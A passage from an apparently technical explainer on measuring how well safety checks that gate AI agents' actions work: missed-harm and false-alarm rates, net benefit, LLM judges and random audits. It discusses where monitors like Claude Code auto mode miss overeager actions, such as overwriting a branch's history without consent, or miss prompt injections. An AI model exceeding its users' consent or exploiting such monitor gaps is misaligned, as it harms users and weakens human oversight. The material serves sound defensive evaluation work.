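| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
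|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-harm rate | 23 of 100 | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 423 of 9,900 | 4.3% | 3.9% to 4.7% |
| Harm rate just below the cut-off (score 0.01) | 15 of 1,500 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Harm rate just above the cut-off (score 0.05) | 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

The missed-harm rate has much the widest interval because only 100 of the actions were harmful.

The last two rows check calibration near the threshold. If the threshold of 0.02 was derived from costs, each harm rate must be on the same side of 2% as its score. Scorer A passes because both of its intervals exclude 2%. Scorer C would fail just below the threshold, and scorer B just above it. The check needs a fair number of labels. With 40 labelled actions just above the threshold, two of them harmful, the interval would run from 1% to 17%, which includes 2%.

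The team should also break these rates down by action type. In the earlier example, where shell commands and file edits share a score of 0.03, their combined harm rate passes the check, but the rate for edits alone is 0.4%. Estimating a separate rate for each type requires many more labels, however. If a type has 10 harmful actions and the system misses 2, the interval for its missed-harm rate runs from 6% to 51%.

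The length of a run may also matter. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges that graded web agents. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The paper does not rerun that analysis or claim that length alone caused the drop.

### Net benefit and decision curves

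A team can't tell from the two error rates alone whether moving the threshold is worthwhile. Medical statisticians combine them in a measure called net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes their example of a surgeon deciding before a prostate operation whether to remove the seminal vesicles too, based on the predicted probability that the cancer has spread there.

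For a threshold t,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of harmful actions escalated, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of all actions. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the same unit as catches. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the profit P of treating someone who has the disease and the loss L of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile above a probability of L/(L + P), and the odds at that threshold are L/P. When a review costs 1 and a harm costs 50, a false alarm loses 1 and a catch gains 49. The threshold is then 1/50, or 0.02, and each false alarm cancels 1/49 of a catch.

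Scorer A's net benefit at 0.02 is 0.0077 − 0.0423/49, or 0.0068 per action. This is equivalent to catching 68 harmful actions in every 10,000 with no false alarms. Each catch is worth 49, so the unrounded net benefit is worth 3,350 over 10,000 actions, which matches the drop in total cost from 5,000 with no review to 1,650 with scorer A.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Each threshold t is the cut-off for the score and also determines the weight. The plot includes two policies that need no model, escalating everything and escalating nothing. Here are three points on each scorer's curve, as net benefit per 10,000 actions.

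| | t = 0.005 | t = 0.02 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 68 | 52 |
| B | 50 | −102 | −120 |
| C | 75 | 56 | 52 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 68 | 30 |
| Escalate everything | 50 | −102 | −1,000 |
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rothblum and Yona explain that a model counts as clinically harmful if, at some threshold, it does worse than the better of the two simple policies. Scorer B does worse at both 0.02 and 0.1. Scorer E matches A at 0.02 but does worse than A at thresholds on either side, so a team that isn't sure how to weigh missed cases against false alarms should look at the curve over all the thresholds it considers plausible.

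Net benefit is also useful when one model ranks better and another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* compares two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can see which model leads to better decisions by comparing their net benefit at the doctor's own threshold, but not from the differences in AUROC and calibration alone.

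A team that found its cut-off by trial on labelled actions should calculate net benefit at that cut-off, but set the weight from the relative harm of the two kinds of error instead of from the cut-off. Scorer B with a cut-off of 0.50 and a weight of 1/49 then has the same net benefit as scorer A.

Estimates of net benefit have a margin of error. With 10,000 labelled actions, the 95% interval for scorer A's saving runs from about 2,500 to 4,200. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the team calculates it on the same data it used to build the scorer. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) compared ways of correcting this bias in simulations, and repeated tenfold cross-validation did best.

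### What two published error rates can show

Claude Code's auto mode was the starting mode of interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic found that the mode's check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

Anthropic doesn't give the count behind the 17%. If it was 9 of 52, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. The first, faster pass missed 6.6%, which matches no whole number out of 52, so the rates may be averages over several runs. The interval for the false-alarm rate is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%.

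The missed-harm rate also depends on the kind of harm. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, the check missed 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history. Consent is probably in doubt less often when an agent tries to leak secrets. In a later test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, hardening the check cut its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the rate on real traffic.

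The figures of 0.4% and 17% describe one operating point on a ROC curve. The first pass alone gives another, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Neither pair measures calibration, because the classifier returns a verdict, not a score that could be compared with a harm rate.

To estimate how often a block is right, a team has to assume a base rate. If 0.1% of the actions that reach the classifier are harmful, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be right. At a base rate of 1%, about two blocks in three would be right, and at 0.01%, about one in 50. The missed-harm rate is uncertain, but at the 0.1% base rate, the share of blocks that are right stays between 15% and 19% across its plausible range. The number of harmful actions that get through varies far more, from 9 to 30 in 100,000.

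Under the same assumption, the first pass alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions. The second pass removes roughly 8,100 of those false alarms but lets through about 10 more harmful actions. It is worthwhile unless missing one harmful action is worse than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm also does less harm here than in the running example, because the agent usually tries another way and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

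OpenAI's page on Codex gives similar figures for its reviewing agent.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in real use | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

The rows aren't comparable. Trębacz and colleagues measured approvals on requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% is a false-alarm rate only if those users were right to approve them. It also applies only to the small share of actions that leave the sandbox. The 9.7% comes from synthetic cases, and Anthropic's own results show how much a miss rate can differ between real and synthetic cases.

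Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. However, these rates reflect both the agent's own resistance and the check's effect. With no check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models on average, so the zero success rate in auto mode is weak evidence about its classifier. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without the check, which suggests that auto-review missed about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version.

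### Precision at a realistic base rate

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) recalculates the precision of several language-model judges at a much lower fault rate than in its test set. The test set comes from a simulated customer-support desk and has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by a single change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund.

One 14-billion-parameter judge model saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. In the test set, where three-quarters of the runs were faulty, about 85% of its alarms were right. Mohammadi calculates that only 9% would be right if 5% of runs were faulty.

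The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to 3.6%. At zero, its precision would be 100% at any fault rate. At 3.6%, its precision would be 55% if 5% of runs were faulty, and about 19% at scorer A's base rate of 1%. A majority vote of three samples from the model produced one false alarm, which lowers the estimated precision at a 5% fault rate from 100% to 82%.

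The study also shows that a judge can flag many faulty runs without being able to tell them from correct ones. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged, so the judge that read only the reply could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. A smaller model caught 99% of the faults by flagging 397 of all 400 runs. Comparing each faulty run with its correct original reveals this problem. A team could make the same comparison by pairing a harmful deletion with a similar one that is safe because a backup exists.

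The assumed base rate should come from data where possible. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports the share of accepted code changes that would be correct if 16.7% of incoming changes were wrong. The 16.7% is the share of changes that were rejected after passing their tests (1,162 of 6,973). Mohammadi's precision figures are for one simulated environment and two fairly small models, so the rates won't carry over to other agents.

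### The labels that review doesn't provide

In ordinary use, a team learns whether an action was harmful only if it reviews that action. With scorer A, reviewers look at 500 actions and find 77 harmful ones. Nobody looks at any of the other 9,500 unless someone happens to notice damage it caused.

From the reviewed actions, the team can calculate precision and the harm rate just above the cut-off. It can also calculate net benefit, which counts only catches and false alarms, and so can tell that its threshold saves 3,350. It can estimate the false-alarm rate closely, because nearly all the allowed actions are harmless. But it can't calculate the missed-harm rate, the harm rate among allowed actions or the harm rate just below the cut-off. With scorer C, reviewers would see 100 actions, 57 of them harmful, and might think the system was working very well. They couldn't tell from their records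 that 400 allowed actions had a harm rate of 5%.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of allowed actions. An audit can happen after the action has run, so it doesn't delay the agent, and the auditor can see what the action did.

A 1% audit of scorer A's allowed actions covers 95 of them and finds 0.23 harmful ones on average. Each harmful action found counts as 100 missed harms, so the estimate averages 23, which is the true number. But any single audit gives an estimate of 0, 100, 200 and so on. About four audits in five find no harmful actions, which gives an estimated missed-harm rate of 0%. Finding one gives an estimate of 100 misses alongside the 77 catches, a rate of 56%. The true rate is 23%. An audit that finds no harmful actions shows only that the harm rate among allowed actions is probably below 3%, when the base rate among all actions is already just 1%.

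The team can audit some actions with higher probability than others, as long as it knows each probability. If it audits an action with probability φ and finds it harmful, it should count it as 1/φ. Each harmful action then adds φ × 1/φ = 1 to the estimated total on average, even if the risk score is poor. But every allowed action needs some chance of being audited. If the team audited only the actions scored 0.01, it would miss the 8 harmful ones scored 0.001, along with any attacker who had learned to get a score of 0.001.

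Ameur and colleagues add a model's guess to this method. For N actions, with g as the guess for an action, y as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and R as 1 if the team audits it and 0 if not, the estimated harm rate is

(1/N) Σ [ g + (R/φ) · (y − g) ]

The first term is the guess, and the second corrects it using the audited actions. The researchers prove that the estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are wrong, as long as the team fixes the probabilities beforehand, draws the audits independently and never uses an action's own label to make its guess. They apply the formula to agents' success rates. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the formula's largest bias was below 0.003, while correcting every agent's result with the same two judge error rates was off by up to 0.245.

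Good guesses help much less when harm is rare. In a 1% audit, the estimate of scorer A's 23 missed harms has a standard error of about 48. Using scorer A's own scores as the guesses barely changes that, because a harmful action with a score of 0.01 still differs from its guess by 0.99.

Auditing riskier actions more often helps a little. Ameur and colleagues' rule makes the probability of auditing an action proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the estimated harm rate, subject to a minimum. With the same 95 audits, the team would check about 60 actions at 0.001 and 35 at 0.01, and the standard error would fall to 41.

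Unequal sampling can also leave wide intervals when the target is more common. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of written security rules for Claude Code, a classifier sorted items into three groups, and people labelled 60 from each. Each label represented 63 items in the largest group and 2.4 in the smallest. The classifier found a weighted estimate of 67% of the items it should have, with an interval from 52% to 87%. Test sets with extra harmful actions need similar weights. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this point about net benefit in medical studies that oversample patients with the outcome.

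Finding even ten of scorer A's missed harms would take about 4,100 random audits, more than eight times the 500 reviews the threshold requires. At 95 audits per 10,000 actions, the agent would have to take about 435,000 actions before the team had done that many. A team can estimate the missed-harm rate with less work by staging harmful actions, and OpenAI says it tests on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of harm the team staged, so it still needs some random audits to find the kinds it didn't think of.

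A team that checks its audit results every day also needs wider intervals than usual. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 runs and recalculated a standard 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, a method designed for repeated checks, uses wider intervals, and these contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the streams. Its guarantee covers one unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks, so a team can't simply pool audits from before and after a model update.
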